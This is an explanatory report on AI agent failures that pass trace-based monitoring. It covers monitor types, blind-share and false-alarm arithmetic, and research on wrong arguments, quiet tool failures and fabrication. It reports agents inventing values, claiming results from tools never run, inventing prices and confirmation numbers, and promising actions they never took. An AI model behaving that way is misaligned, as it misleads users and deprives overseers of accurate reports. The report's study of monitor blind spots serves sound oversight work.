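# AI agent failures that leave a clean tool-call trace

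## What a trace records and when it counts as clean

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software. Besides answering questions with text, as a chatbot does, an agent can look up a customer's purchases, send an email or move money, and the model chooses which steps to take and in what order. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does while it runs, similarly describes agents as combining reasoning, logic and access to outside information, all connected to a generative model.

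Companies that run agents often record each run and raise an alarm when something in the record looks wrong. This works for crashes and timeouts. But an agent can call the right tools, get no errors, finish normally and still deliver a wrong result. How far an operator can rely on the record depends on how many serious mistakes take this form and which checks find them. This report covers ordinary mistakes, not agents that try to evade a monitor.

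### How an agent run works

A run begins with a request from a person or another program. The agent software passes the request to the model, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. In each model step, the model reads everything so far and produces either text or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies arguments such as an order number. The code around the model, called the harness, executes the call and returns the tool result to the model for the next step. Many tools accept only schema-valid calls, which have the expected fields and data types but may still contain the wrong values. The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer. By then the run may have changed records, such as a refund in a ledger or a seat on a flight.

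A trace records the messages, tool calls, arguments, tool results, errors and timings of one agent run. Engineers usually store it as linked "spans", one for each operation. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical structure, in which an agent's span is the parent of the spans for each tool and model call the agent triggers.

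A trace is separate from the records the agent changes. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Stored traces also vary widely in what they hold. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the record of a tool call should normally include the tool's name, and must include an error type if the call failed. The arguments and the result are "Opt-In". By default, the conventions leave out instructions, inputs and outputs because they are often bulky and sensitive. Two companies can therefore both trace their agents while only one can look up which order number an agent sent. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies,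 likewise do not count a log of identifiers, timestamps and status as a log of inputs and results.

### A refund to the wrong order

In an invented case, a customer of an online shop has two recent orders, a desk lamp for $64 (order A-2041) and a desk fan for $58 (order A-2014). She writes that the lamp arrived with a cracked base and asks for a refund. The agent makes four tool calls.

| Step | Tool call | Tool result | Status | Time |
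|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | find_orders (customer C-881) | A-2041, desk lamp, $64; A-2014, desk fan, $58 | success | 0.3 s |
| 2 | check_policy (order A-2014) | eligible for refund | success | 0.2 s |
| 3 | issue_refund (order A-2014, amount 58.00) | refund accepted | success | 0.9 s |
| 4 | send_confirmation (customer C-881) | message sent | success | 0.4 s |

The final answer tells the customer that her refund is on its way. But the shop has refunded the fan, which she is keeping, instead of the lamp, and has closed her complaint about the lamp. Her refund is $6 too small, and she may never notice. Every call was schema-valid because A-2014 is a correctly formatted number for a real order and 58.00 is a number.

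Ordinary software fails this way too. Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues studied user bug reports in *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017) and distinguished malformed outputs from well-formed but wrong ones, such as the ZIP code of a different city. They call a failure silent when the software does not detect it and a user could not recognise it without knowing how the application should behave. Just over half of the failures they classified were silent. For agents, a silent failure is one that produces no explicit error signal, as in the refund example.

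### Three levels of monitoring

Trace-based monitors raise alarms from the trace alone, without inspecting the state the run left behind. They differ mainly in how much of the trace they use.

A **status** monitor tracks errors, timeouts and latency, as is standard for web services. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from Google's handbook on running large systems, lists latency and errors among its four basic signals. It also notes that a server can return a success code with the wrong content, which only an end-to-end test will detect. In the refund run, four calls succeeded in under two seconds, so a status monitor would detect no problem.

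A **pattern** monitor looks at which tools the agent called, in what order and how often. This can reveal mistakes that status codes do not. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical scheduling agent whose user wants to keep an existing appointment until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels first and then finds no free slot. Every call can return success, but a simple rule that cancellation must follow confirmation would catch the error.

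Such a rule cannot flag the refund run, because a correct run would have used the same four tools in the same order. Pathak and colleagues trained detectors on 16 features of each trace, mostly token counts, timings and the path through the tools. They labelled a trace anomalous if the agent left the expected path, repeated a tool or agent, or hit an error. On traces from a stock-market assistant, the best detector missed only 13 of 438 anomalies. But the refund run follows the expected path, uses each tool once and has no errors, so it would be labelled normal, and even a detector that matched the labels perfectly would miss it.

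A **content** monitor checks whether the arguments and results make sense. It may use fixed rules or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another model's run. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes rules about a single call from rules that relate a call to earlier data in the trace or set a time limit. Such structural rules do not judge the meaning of free text. The refund passes every structural rule that a careful shop would be likely to write: the amount is modest and matches the price of the order, the order belongs to the customer, and its number appeared in an earlier tool result. To find the error, a monitor has to compare "lamp" in the customer's message with "desk fan" in the order. An LLM judge could do that, provided the shop had stored the message, the arguments and the results.

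Even this level fails if both orders were for the same lamp and the customer wrote only that her lamp had arrived cracked. Nothing in the trace would then distinguish the right order from the wrong one, and someone would have to ask her. A strict judge might mark the agent down for not asking, but it would do the same on runs where the agent happened to guess right.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found the same limit in database queries. A service that ignores one of two search filters returns a plausible count with a success code. The fault cannot be detected from that response alone, so finding it requires further queries to the same service.

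### Four cells and three rates

A trace is clean if a stated monitor, at a stated threshold, raises no alarm on it. Cleanness therefore depends on the monitor as well as the run. The refund trace is clean for a status monitor and a pattern monitor, but quite possibly not for an LLM judge. A clean trace is also different from a silent failure. An agent that repeats one search forty times and then gives a wrong answer has failed silently, but a pattern monitor may well flag its trace. A run with a single timeout contains an explicit error, but its trace is clean for a monitor that raises an alarm only at the third timeout.

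Every run falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the monitor raised an alarm and whether the result was wrong. Here is an invented example with 1,000 runs. Every wrong result in it is a consequential failure, meaning that it would cause harm or loss if someone acted on it or left it uncorrected.

| | Wrong result | Right result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| No alarm | 40 | 810 | 850 |
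| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Three rates follow from the table.

- The **blind share** is the fraction of consequential failures on which the monitor raises no alarm: 40 of 100, or 40%.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the fraction of correct runs that the monitor flags: 90 of 900, or 10%.
- The **residual error rate** is the fraction of unflagged runs that are wrong: 40 of 850, or 4.7%.

The blind share and the residual error rate are easy to confuse because both count the same 40 runs. A manager who hears that only 4.7% of unflagged runs are wrong may conclude that the monitor catches nearly every failure, when it misses two in five. The 4.7% should be compared with the 10% error rate that would apply with no monitor. The monitor has roughly halved the error rate among runs that people accept without review, but it has also raised 150 alarms, 90 of them false. According to Google's chapter,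 when alerts come too often, employees skim or ignore them, including the real ones.

The rates are connected. If *p* is the share of all runs that are wrong, *b* the blind share and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

residual error rate = *bp* / (*bp* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)).

With the figures above, this gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.81), which is again 4.7%. With the same monitor, the residual error rate is 0.9% for an agent that is wrong in 2% of runs and 16% for one that is wrong in 30%. The monitor misses the same share of wrong runs in all three cases, so a low residual error rate may simply mean that the agent is rarely wrong.

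### Why there is no single blind share

No single number gives the fraction of agent failures that leave a clean trace, and the most obvious reason is that monitors differ. Dip and colleagues planted silent faults in the services an agent was using and compared several ways of detecting them. Outcome Monitors, a method that learns rules from normal responses, flagged 3.5% of the runs with a fault. An LLM judge that also received the results of extra consistency queries flagged 82.4%. If each faulted run counts as a failure, the two methods missed 96.5% and 17.6% of failures on the same benchmark. (This is only an approximation, since unguarded agents gave a wrong count in 74.0% of faulted runs.) The judge also raised more false alarms, flagging 13.9% of fault-free runs against 6.2% for Outcome Monitors, and it had evidence that an ordinary trace would not contain.

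Wang, Pei and their co-authors report an impressive blind share of zero: in a small test, their detector caught all 72 faulty runs and flagged none of the 24 clean ones. Some of their tasks closely resemble the invented refund. In these, the experimenters altered one decision so that, for instance, the program selected the other of two orders. But the detector also had snapshots of the system's state, which go beyond the trace, and the experimenters planted the faults, so it would be rash to expect the same figure in a live shop.

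The blind share also depends on the monitor's threshold. Suppose the operator of the invented monitor makes it more sensitive, so that it flags 80 of the 100 wrong runs and 270 of the 900 correct ones. The blind share falls from 40% to 20%, but the false-alarm rate triples to 30%. A monitor that flags every run has a blind share of zero and is useless, so a buyer can learn very little from a blind share quoted without a false-alarm rate.

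The share of failures a monitor misses also depends on the mix of tasks, which affects the kinds of failure that occur. A monitor might miss 10% of failures involving a crashed tool and 80% of failures involving the wrong record. If one failure in five is of the wrong-record kind and the rest are crashes, it misses 24% overall. If three in five are of the wrong-record kind, the same monitor misses 52%. This is one reason a share measured on agent benchmarks, or in software incident records, may not apply to a particular company's agents.

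The blind share also depends on which failures are counted. Suppose 30 of the 100 wrong results in the table were harmless and the monitor had flagged 25 of those. It would then have flagged 35 of the 70 consequential failures, and the blind share would rise from 40% to 50%. A similar problem affects the stock-market detector's miss rate of about 3% (13 of 438), which covers unusual traces rather than wrong results. An agent that calls a tool twice may still give the right answer, so the 3% is weak evidence of how often the detector misses wrong results.

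### Four kinds of check

Trace-based monitoring uses the record of a run to raise alarms. Output verification checks the agent's answer, or the state it left behind, against what the task required. In a spot-check, a person reviews a sample of finished runs. An outcome audit compares what the agent reported with what later turned out to be true.

Each could in principle find the misdirected refund, but none does so automatically. Anthropic's guide includes a sample test for a refund agent that checks, among other things, that the ticket is resolved and a refund has been processed. The shop's records would meet both conditions because a refund did go through, so the test would have to specify the order to catch the error.

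## How a wrong result arises without an error

The agent's only mistake in the misdirected refund was writing A-2014 instead of A-2041. Wrong results can also arise without an error when a tool returns bad data with a success code, when the agent makes up a value it could not get, or when it has the right value but answers with something else. Whether a monitor can catch one of these mistakes depends on what the mistake leaves in the trace.

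Most of the evidence comes from fault injection, in which experimenters insert a known error into a run and watch what follows. These experiments measure how agents behave after an error but cannot measure how often errors occur in ordinary use, because the experimenters choose which errors to insert and where.

### A valid call with the wrong argument

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) introduced an error very similar to the refund mistake in more than a thousand runs. The agents used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. After the model wrote its first tool call, but before the harness executed it, the test software replaced one argument with a wrong value of the right type, such as Manchester for London, another patient's identifier or a date 180 days off. The agent received the result of the altered call and continued. A typical trace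 would contain a question about London, a successful call about Manchester, an accurate weather report for Manchester and an answer that presents that report as London's.

Gurram paired each altered run with a run of the same model on the same task without the swap. A program scored both runs: it derived the correct call from the request, then checked the tools, the executed arguments, any records the agent had changed and the values in its answer. Across 1,085 pairs, the error rate was 52.4% without the swap and 74.5% with it.

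That average includes many runs in which the swap had nothing to act on. In 351 pairs, the agent ran no tool at all with or without the swap. In another 376, the altered run executed at least one call and no call failed validation. There the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%, or by 44.7 points. Agents had solved 277 of these 376 tasks without the swap, and they got 186 of the 277 wrong with it. (Gurram treats this subset as descriptive, since what happened after the swap determines which pairs belong to it.)

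The agents could have recovered by noticing the wrong city in the result and calling the tool again. But in 157 of the 286 pairs in the whole experiment that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument, and in 135 of those 157, the answer also contained values that the correct call would not have supported. In 39 other pairs, the agent refused to answer, which a user would at least notice.

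A status monitor does not help catch a swapped argument. Gurram tested one that intervened at the second error of a run. It intervened in 3.2% of 374 runs with a swapped argument and in 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one.

A panel of three LLM judges, voting by majority, also missed most of the effect. On the same 1,085 pairs, it registered a rise of only 2.5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The judges did not see the traces. They compared the final answer with a reference text such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which describes the task without giving the temperature, and they marked about two thirds of the answers wrong whether or not the software had swapped an argument. The result is a good reason not to grade answers against vague references, but it is weak evidence about whether LLM judges can detect wrong arguments when they see both the request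 and the executed call. Gurram also tried a check that compares the request with the call directly. It separated altered runs from unaltered ones, partly because the swap itself creates the mismatch that the check measures.

The size of the effect may not carry over to current agents. The tools were simulated, and the seven models, which include GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, are old. All of them ran in one harness, which did not show the model what parameters each tool accepts. When Gurram added that information, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on unaltered tasks rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The mistake was also introduced by the test software. In live use, whatever leads an agent to write the wrong order number may also keep it from noticing the result, a possibility the experiment cannot test.

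### A tool that returns wrong data

Sometimes the agent sends the right call and the tool returns the wrong answer. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) compared how agents react to tool failures with and without an error message. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments such as a file system, a travel booking service and a trading platform. In most trials, a single tool call went wrong. In a "loud" failure, the call timed out, the tool had disappeared or a parameter had a new name, and the agent received an error message. In a "quiet" failure, the call succeeded but the test software altered the result, for instance by changing a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

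Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed 1,694, leaving out those in which the planned fault never occurred. An LLM judge was given the affected tool result and what the agent wrote next, but no information about whether there had been a fault. It then classified whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
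| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A normal result | 26.8% |

Agents complained about more than a quarter of the sound results (the last figure), so some of the apparent detections in the middle figure are probably complaints they would have made anyway. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the agent remarked on a problem at that step would miss 41% of the altered results and flag 27% of the sound ones. These figures are approximate, as the judge agreed with a human coder on 86% of the trials that both had labelled.

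The three loud failures call for different responses, namely retrying, finding another tool or rewriting the call. Yet agents noticed all three at almost the same rate, between 91% and 92%, so the error message itself seems to alert them. For one pair of models, Kraishan added an instruction to check after every call whether the result was as expected, and detection of quiet failures went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

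The altered results had little effect on the records the agents left behind. After a quiet failure, 60.4% of trials ended in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model and task. Two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time, so the difference is within ordinary variation. But if an agent only reads a wrong value and passes it on to the user, the user is misinformed even though the database is correct, and a check of the final state would pass the run.

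In longer tasks the agent may also feed a bad value into a later call. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin et al., 2026) tested agents on retail tasks that take at least five tool calls, where the output of one call is often the input of another. It replaced some of the tools an agent needed with broken versions, always leaving at least one other route to the answer. Some broken tools returned an error message, and others silently returned a wrong value. The silent failures reduced accuracy the most for every model in the comparison. Agents never used an error message as an argument in a later call, but they reused the silent wrong value in 42.2% of cases (55.9% for GPT-5.4).

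Many of these wrong values were absurd, such as "tuna" from a tool that should return the status of a refund. A content monitor with a list of permitted statuses would catch that, so the experiment partly measures how often agents overlook errors that a simple rule could find. It does not show how agents would treat a wrong but believable status, such as "refunded" for a refund that is still pending.

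*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) used more realistic bad data. Its test suite replays a task with one tool response changed. Five agent set-ups each ran 120 scenarios and passed between 77 and 105 of them. When the fault was a timeout, a server error, a refused permission or a changed field name, the five together passed 184 of 200 tests. When a tool returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data without an error, they passed 95 of 200. Even the best agent passed only 29 of its 40 such tests.

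In one scenario, a user asks for the most recent figure for India's population. The tool returns 1.21 billion, from the 2011 census, instead of about 1.43 billion for 2024. Three of the five set-ups presented the old figure as current. The tool result included the year, so a content monitor could have used the trace to detect that the figure was out of date. In the case Dip and colleagues studied, where a search filter was ignored, the resulting count includes no such clue.

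Automatic retries, the usual remedy for unreliable tools, do not help when a tool returns bad data without an error. When Mazumder and Lia added them to the weakest agent, it went from passing 3 of 10 timeout tests to all 10, but on stale data it went from 4 to 3. A stale figure arrives without an error, so nothing triggers a retry. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and advise treating the results as a hypothesis, but the gap between 184 and 95 is large enough to take seriously.

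### The agent fills a gap by itself

When a tool returns an error or nothing useful, the agent can say so or answer anyway. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), a study of 1,024 test items, counts an unsupported answer as fabrication if the agent invents a value, repeats corrupted content, or reads missing data as zero or "none". The last is particularly easy to miss because a statement like "The customer has no outstanding invoices" sounds like a finding even if the invoice system returned nothing usable.

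*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measured how often tool faults lead agents to give fabricated answers, using a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server. Four agents attempted 30 multi-step tasks under nine types of fault, for 2,100 faulted runs in total. The researchers checked each final answer against the truth and classed it as correct, an honest failure (no result, or a report that the data was unavailable), or fabricated (an assertion of wrong or unsupported values). Agents fabricated answers in 17.3% of faulted runs, ranging from about 6% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model.

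Kaynar and colleagues found that agents that kept retrying a broken tool invented answers less often. Among runs with a fault that retrying could not fix, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it at most once. Outcomes also varied with the type of fault. When the system denied permission, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest failure. When a tool returned truncated data that looked complete, 38.3% ended in fabrication. In one such run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

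Kaynar and colleagues call this mechanism silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees it, without retrying or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on it. In 554 of the 609 runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. To check that the response's content was the cause, they kept the fault at the same point in the task and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with a plain refusal.

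"Fabrication" is a slightly misleading word for the sales example, because the agent did correct arithmetic on half the data rather than inventing a figure. A program can detect a reported figure that neither appears in the tool results nor follows from them, but that check would miss the $32,000, which is exactly the sum of the rows in the trace.

The same researchers tested a second, stronger model as a monitor. Once an error appears in the trace, the monitor reviews every later step and can send the agent a correction. Before the agent submits its final answer, ordinary code checks whether the main values appear in any tool output and recalculates sums and averages from the retrieved rows. The model then checks only whether the answer addresses the question. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once. An earlier version asked the model whether the answer was fabricated. Of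 its 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

With the full monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of faulted runs, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Most of this gain came from faults other than truncated data. On truncated data, fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with that fault, because it acts only after an error and a truncated result does not produce one. An instruction to report missing data honestly had the same weakness, since an agent cannot report a gap that it has not noticed. The instruction reduced fabrication overall to 13.7%, but on truncated data the rate went from 38% to 40%.

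Agents can also invent a result when no tool has failed. In Gurram's experiment, they reported results from tools they had never run in up to 42.5% of traces, depending on the model. Much of this happened because some models wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, and the harness accepted the answer and ended the run before executing the call. The answer then gave whatever the model expected the tool to return. A status monitor would show no error in such a trace because no tool ran, but a simple pattern rule that an agent must call a tool before reporting its result would flag the run.

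### The right value was within reach

In the remaining cases, the tools work and produce the correct value, but the agent answers with something else. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur et al., 2026) presents a method for locating the step where this happens. In the study, agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions using PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water. PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations the agents had set up. For the 137 questions with numerical answers, they checked three things about each run.

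- **Build:** did any of the agent's simulations produce the correct value?
- **Exposure:** if so, did the agent see that value in a tool result?
- **Closure:** if it saw the value, did it choose the matching answer?

Exposure and closure are conditional rates, so multiplying the three rates gives the share of runs in which the agent computed the right value, saw it and used it. The other correct answers come from lucky guesses and near misses.

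The researchers compared two ways of delivering the simulator's report. In one, the harness pasted the report into the conversation. In the other, it saved the report to a file and gave the agent a table of contents, as many harnesses now do with long tool outputs.

| Model and delivery | Build | Exposure | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, report in the conversation | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
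| GPT-5.2, report in a file | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.1, report in the conversation | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1, report in a file | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |

The build rates barely differ, so the agents were about as good at setting up the simulation either way, and the losses came later. For GPT-5.2, the product of the three rates falls from about 60% to 47%. In a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues stopped 131 GPT-5.2 runs just after the first successful simulation and continued each one both ways. Accuracy was 9.4 points lower when the report was in a file.

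Besides its report, PHREEQC can write chosen values to a second file, with more digits. When the report was in a file, GPT-5.2 did not open it in 60.3% of runs and usually read the second file instead. In one GPT-5.1 run, the correct answer to a pH question was 2.751, as printed in the report. The agent read 2.75065 in the second file, truncated it and chose 2.750. Among runs where rounding gave the right option and truncating gave a wrong one, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong one in 26 of 35 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 35.

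Telling the agents to round correctly did not help, which suggests the problem was not simply a weakness at rounding. When the researchers told them to answer from the report, closure rose to about 99% for both GPT models.

A pH of 2.750 instead of 2.751 would harm few people, but it counted as a mistake here because the answer options often differed only in the last digit. The figures therefore show where an agent loses a correct value, but give little indication of how often the loss is serious. Rounding explains only part of the loss, since GPT-5.1 still lost 8.5 points when the researchers counted every cut-off answer as correct.

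The three stages leave different evidence. In a closure failure, the trace contains the correct value in a tool result and a different one in the answer. In an exposure failure, the correct value never enters the trace, and a monitor could notice at most that the agent did not open the report. In a build failure, the agent sets up the wrong simulation, and only someone who knows how to set up the right one is likely to notice.

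### Which mistakes leave a contradiction in the trace

A trace can contradict itself only if it contains two pieces of information about the same fact. Whether it contains both depends more on the details of the case than on how the wrong result arose.

| Mechanism | Leaves a contradiction | Leaves none |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong argument | The customer wrote "lamp" and the agent refunded the fan | The customer has two identical lamps on order and did not say which one broke |
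| Wrong data from a tool | The user asked for the latest population and the result is from 2011 | The service ignored a filter and returned a plausible count |
| Gap filled by the agent | The answer gives a figure that no tool returned | The answer correctly adds up half the rows |
| Right value not used | A tool result gives 2.75065 and the answer is 2.750 | The right value is in a file that the agent never opened |

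A status monitor misses every case in the table because none of them produces an error. A content monitor might catch the cases in the middle column. For those in the right-hand column, reading the trace more closely may raise suspicion, for instance about an unopened file, but establishing the correct answer requires information from outside the trace, such as a second query, the full sales table or a reply from the customer.

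## The case for monitoring the process

A monitor that misses many wrong results may still be worth having. It can raise an alarm while the agent is still working, costs very little per run, and does not require a known correct answer. It can also detect that an agent broke a rule while producing a result that looks correct.

### Early, cheap and without an answer key

A monitor can start with the first tool call, whereas spot-checks and outcome audits need a finished run, and output verification needs an answer or a changed record. In the misdirected refund, the agent checked the refund policy for the fan at step 2, and an alarm then would have come before any money moved. After step 4, the shop has to get the money back and write to the customer again.

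Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, built a monitor for this purpose. They trained a small neural network on finished runs labeled as successes or failures. During a new run, the network updates a risk score after every step, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score first passes a threshold. In one example, an agent was helping a customer whose phone could not send picture messages. The agent kept repeating repairs without changing the phone's network mode. The monitor raised an alarm at step 13, and the agent gave up at step 20. On four benchmarks, with thresholds chosen to allow false alarms on 10% of successful runs, the monitor flagged between 56% and 93% of failed runs.

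Monitors like this are also fast, because they do not call a language model. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that takes about 0.2 milliseconds to score a step, plus 0.7 milliseconds to prepare the data. The rules that Gurram tested take about 7 microseconds per trace, while the agent's own model takes a median of 3.6 seconds. An operator can therefore monitor every run, not just the sample that people could read.

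A monitor can also check a run without knowing the correct outcome. For example, the rule that a scheduling agent may cancel an appointment only after confirming a new one applies to every customer, so nobody has to work out in advance which appointment each customer should end up with. This advantage is smaller for monitors that learn from data, because someone has to check the results of the training runs, though not of each new run. Huang and colleagues needed runs with known outcomes, and Dubey needed runs known to be healthy.

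### Breaches behind a correct result

The most distinctive argument for monitoring the process is that an agent can break a rule and still reach the correct end state. Much of the evidence comes from tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop and must follow a written policy. The benchmark scores success mainly by whether the database ends up in the right state, so an agent that quotes a nonexistent rule along the way still passes if it reaches that state.

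Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, went back over the successful runs and asked whether the agent had

- taken only actions that the policy allows,
- described the policy correctly,
- done what it told the customer it had done,
- reported data as the tools returned it,
- respected the customer's stated wishes, and
- answered the customer's direct questions.

A run counts as a corrupt success if it passes the benchmark but fails on any of these points. Of the runs that passed, 27 to 78% were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain.

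| Model and domain | Successful runs | Successful with no breach | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, the Mistral model scores higher than the Kimi model on plain success but lower once breaches count. Some breaches would matter a good deal to a customer. Mistral's agent made up prices and confirmation numbers, and GPT-5's agent repeatedly promised an action, got the customer's consent and then never made the tool call.

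Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge to find the breaches. They then read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain themselves and confirmed 94 to 95%, depending on the model. This check supports the breaches the judge reported but doesn't measure how many it missed. The headline range also counts every breach equally, so an agent that slightly misuses the word "forfeited" about a ticket could count as much as one that issues a forbidden refund.

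The finding is a strong argument for examining how agents work, but a weaker one for lightweight monitors. The judge read the whole transcript along with the policy and information about the correct solution, which a live monitor would not have. In the airline domain, forbidden actions made up only 24 to 35% of the breaches, depending on the model. Most of the others concerned what the agent told the customer, which a monitor cannot detect if it sees only the names and order of tool calls.

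Huang and colleagues offer a better guide to what simpler rules can detect. They checked 359 retail runs from a later version of tau-bench against five rules about tool use, all of which a program can apply to the calls. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 21 (about 8%) broke at least one rule. This figure is not directly comparable with the one from the other study because the agents and conditions differ.

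A simple rule, such as flagging runs with no tool calls, is sometimes enough to catch a failure. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes an agent at the chip maker Infineon that extracts values from electronic component datasheets. While testing models for the agent, Ye and Lin found one that gave correct values without ever opening a datasheet. A setting meant to guarantee well-formed answers had also blocked the text that begins a tool call, so the model answered without one and invented the passages it claimed to quote. These runs passed the accuracy check because the values were right. The absence of tool calls was obvious in the log, and a person reading a trace noticed it.

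Ye and Lin then wrote two rules for runs that had passed the accuracy check. One flags a run that never used a tool to read the datasheet. The other flags a run that read the datasheet but never searched its text or extracted a table, as an agent would to double-check a value. The rules raised no alarms on 207 ordinary runs. They caught all 50 planted faults, but that was guaranteed because the researchers had created them by removing the tools whose use the rules check.

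### A detector trained on labelled traces

The IBM study by Pathak and colleagues reports some of the highest scores for a trace monitor, with accuracy of up to 98%. How they built the detector helps explain what that figure means.

They first ran a stock-market assistant, made up of three agents with nine tools, on 525 user requests. They varied the underlying model and the quality of the standing instructions so that the traces would include both orderly and confused runs. They then turned each trace into a row of values for the 16 features described earlier.

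Next they labelled the rows. Experts wrote down the expected path for each request, and a script compared each trace with that path and looked for repeated calls and recorded errors. Finally they trained several detectors on 70% of the traces, tuned them on another 15% and tested them on the rest.

The best detector, XGBoost, learns from both normal and anomalous examples. It builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the mistakes of the earlier ones. A one-class detector called SVDD learns only from normal traces. It draws a boundary around them and flags whatever falls outside. SVDD is more practical for most companies because normal runs are easier to collect than labelled failures. XGBoost classified 98% of test traces correctly, and SVDD 96%. On a second system, which helps with research and writing, the figures were 95% and 90%.

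The weakness is in the labels, whose three criteria all come from the trace. The misdirected refund would therefore count as normal, and so would a run in which the agent calls the expected tools but leaves out half of what the user asked for. Pathak and colleagues list "missing details in final output" among silent failures, but none of their labels covers it.

The detectors relied most on path features, such as the number of tool calls and steps. This is unsurprising because a repeated call was enough to label a trace anomalous, so the detectors largely relearned the labeling rule. They can be useful for finding wasteful loops, which cost money, but the 98% figure doesn't measure how often they would flag a wrong answer reached by a normal path.

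Even by the study's own labels, the detectors did worst on the anomalies that looked most like ordinary work. In the stock-market test, SVDD missed 16 anomalies, including all 13 that XGBoost missed. Pathak and colleagues found that these were mostly short runs that had left the expected path without repeating a tool or hitting an error.

### A detector trained on healthy runs

Dubey's monitor instead learns what usually happens next in healthy runs and raises an alarm when a new run keeps departing from that pattern.

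For each step, the software records three groups of numbers: a numerical summary of the step's text, measures of how uncertain the model was about the words it produced, and facts about the action, such as which tool the agent called and whether the call returned an error. A predictor uses the steps so far to forecast the next step's numbers. Most of the predictor is a fixed random network. Only its last layer is trained, using healthy runs, which takes 1.7 seconds.

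When the next step arrives, the monitor compares it with the forecast. The surprise *q*ₜ at step *t* is the squared forecast error, relative to the usual size of such errors, for whichever number the predictor got most wrong. (The monitor averages this over several predictors.) A single surprising step means little, so the monitor adds surprises up with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which engineers have long used to detect small, lasting changes in a process:

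*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*(*q*ₜ) − *κ*), with *S*₀ = 0.

Here *z*(*q*ₜ) is the surprise on a standardised scale, where zero is ordinary, and *κ* is an allowance the monitor subtracts at every step. The sum remains at zero if surprises stay below the allowance and grows if they stay above it. In this invented example, *κ* is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 2.5.

| Step | Standardised surprise | Running sum | Alarm |
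|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | no |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | no |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | no |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | yes |

No single step here is very unusual, but three mildly odd ones in a row trigger the alarm. The real monitor keeps a separate sum for each of the three groups of numbers and uses the largest. Dubey uses other healthy runs to set the threshold, so that only a chosen share of them, such as 5%, would ever exceed it.

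Dubey tested the monitor on agents using real tools, with faults planted in some of the runs. Detection rates varied widely across the nine collections of runs, but they clearly depended on the type of fault.

| Planted fault | Share detected, lowest to highest collection |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| Tool errors pile up | 17–100% |
| Tool returns garbled data | 5–50% |
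| Tool returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

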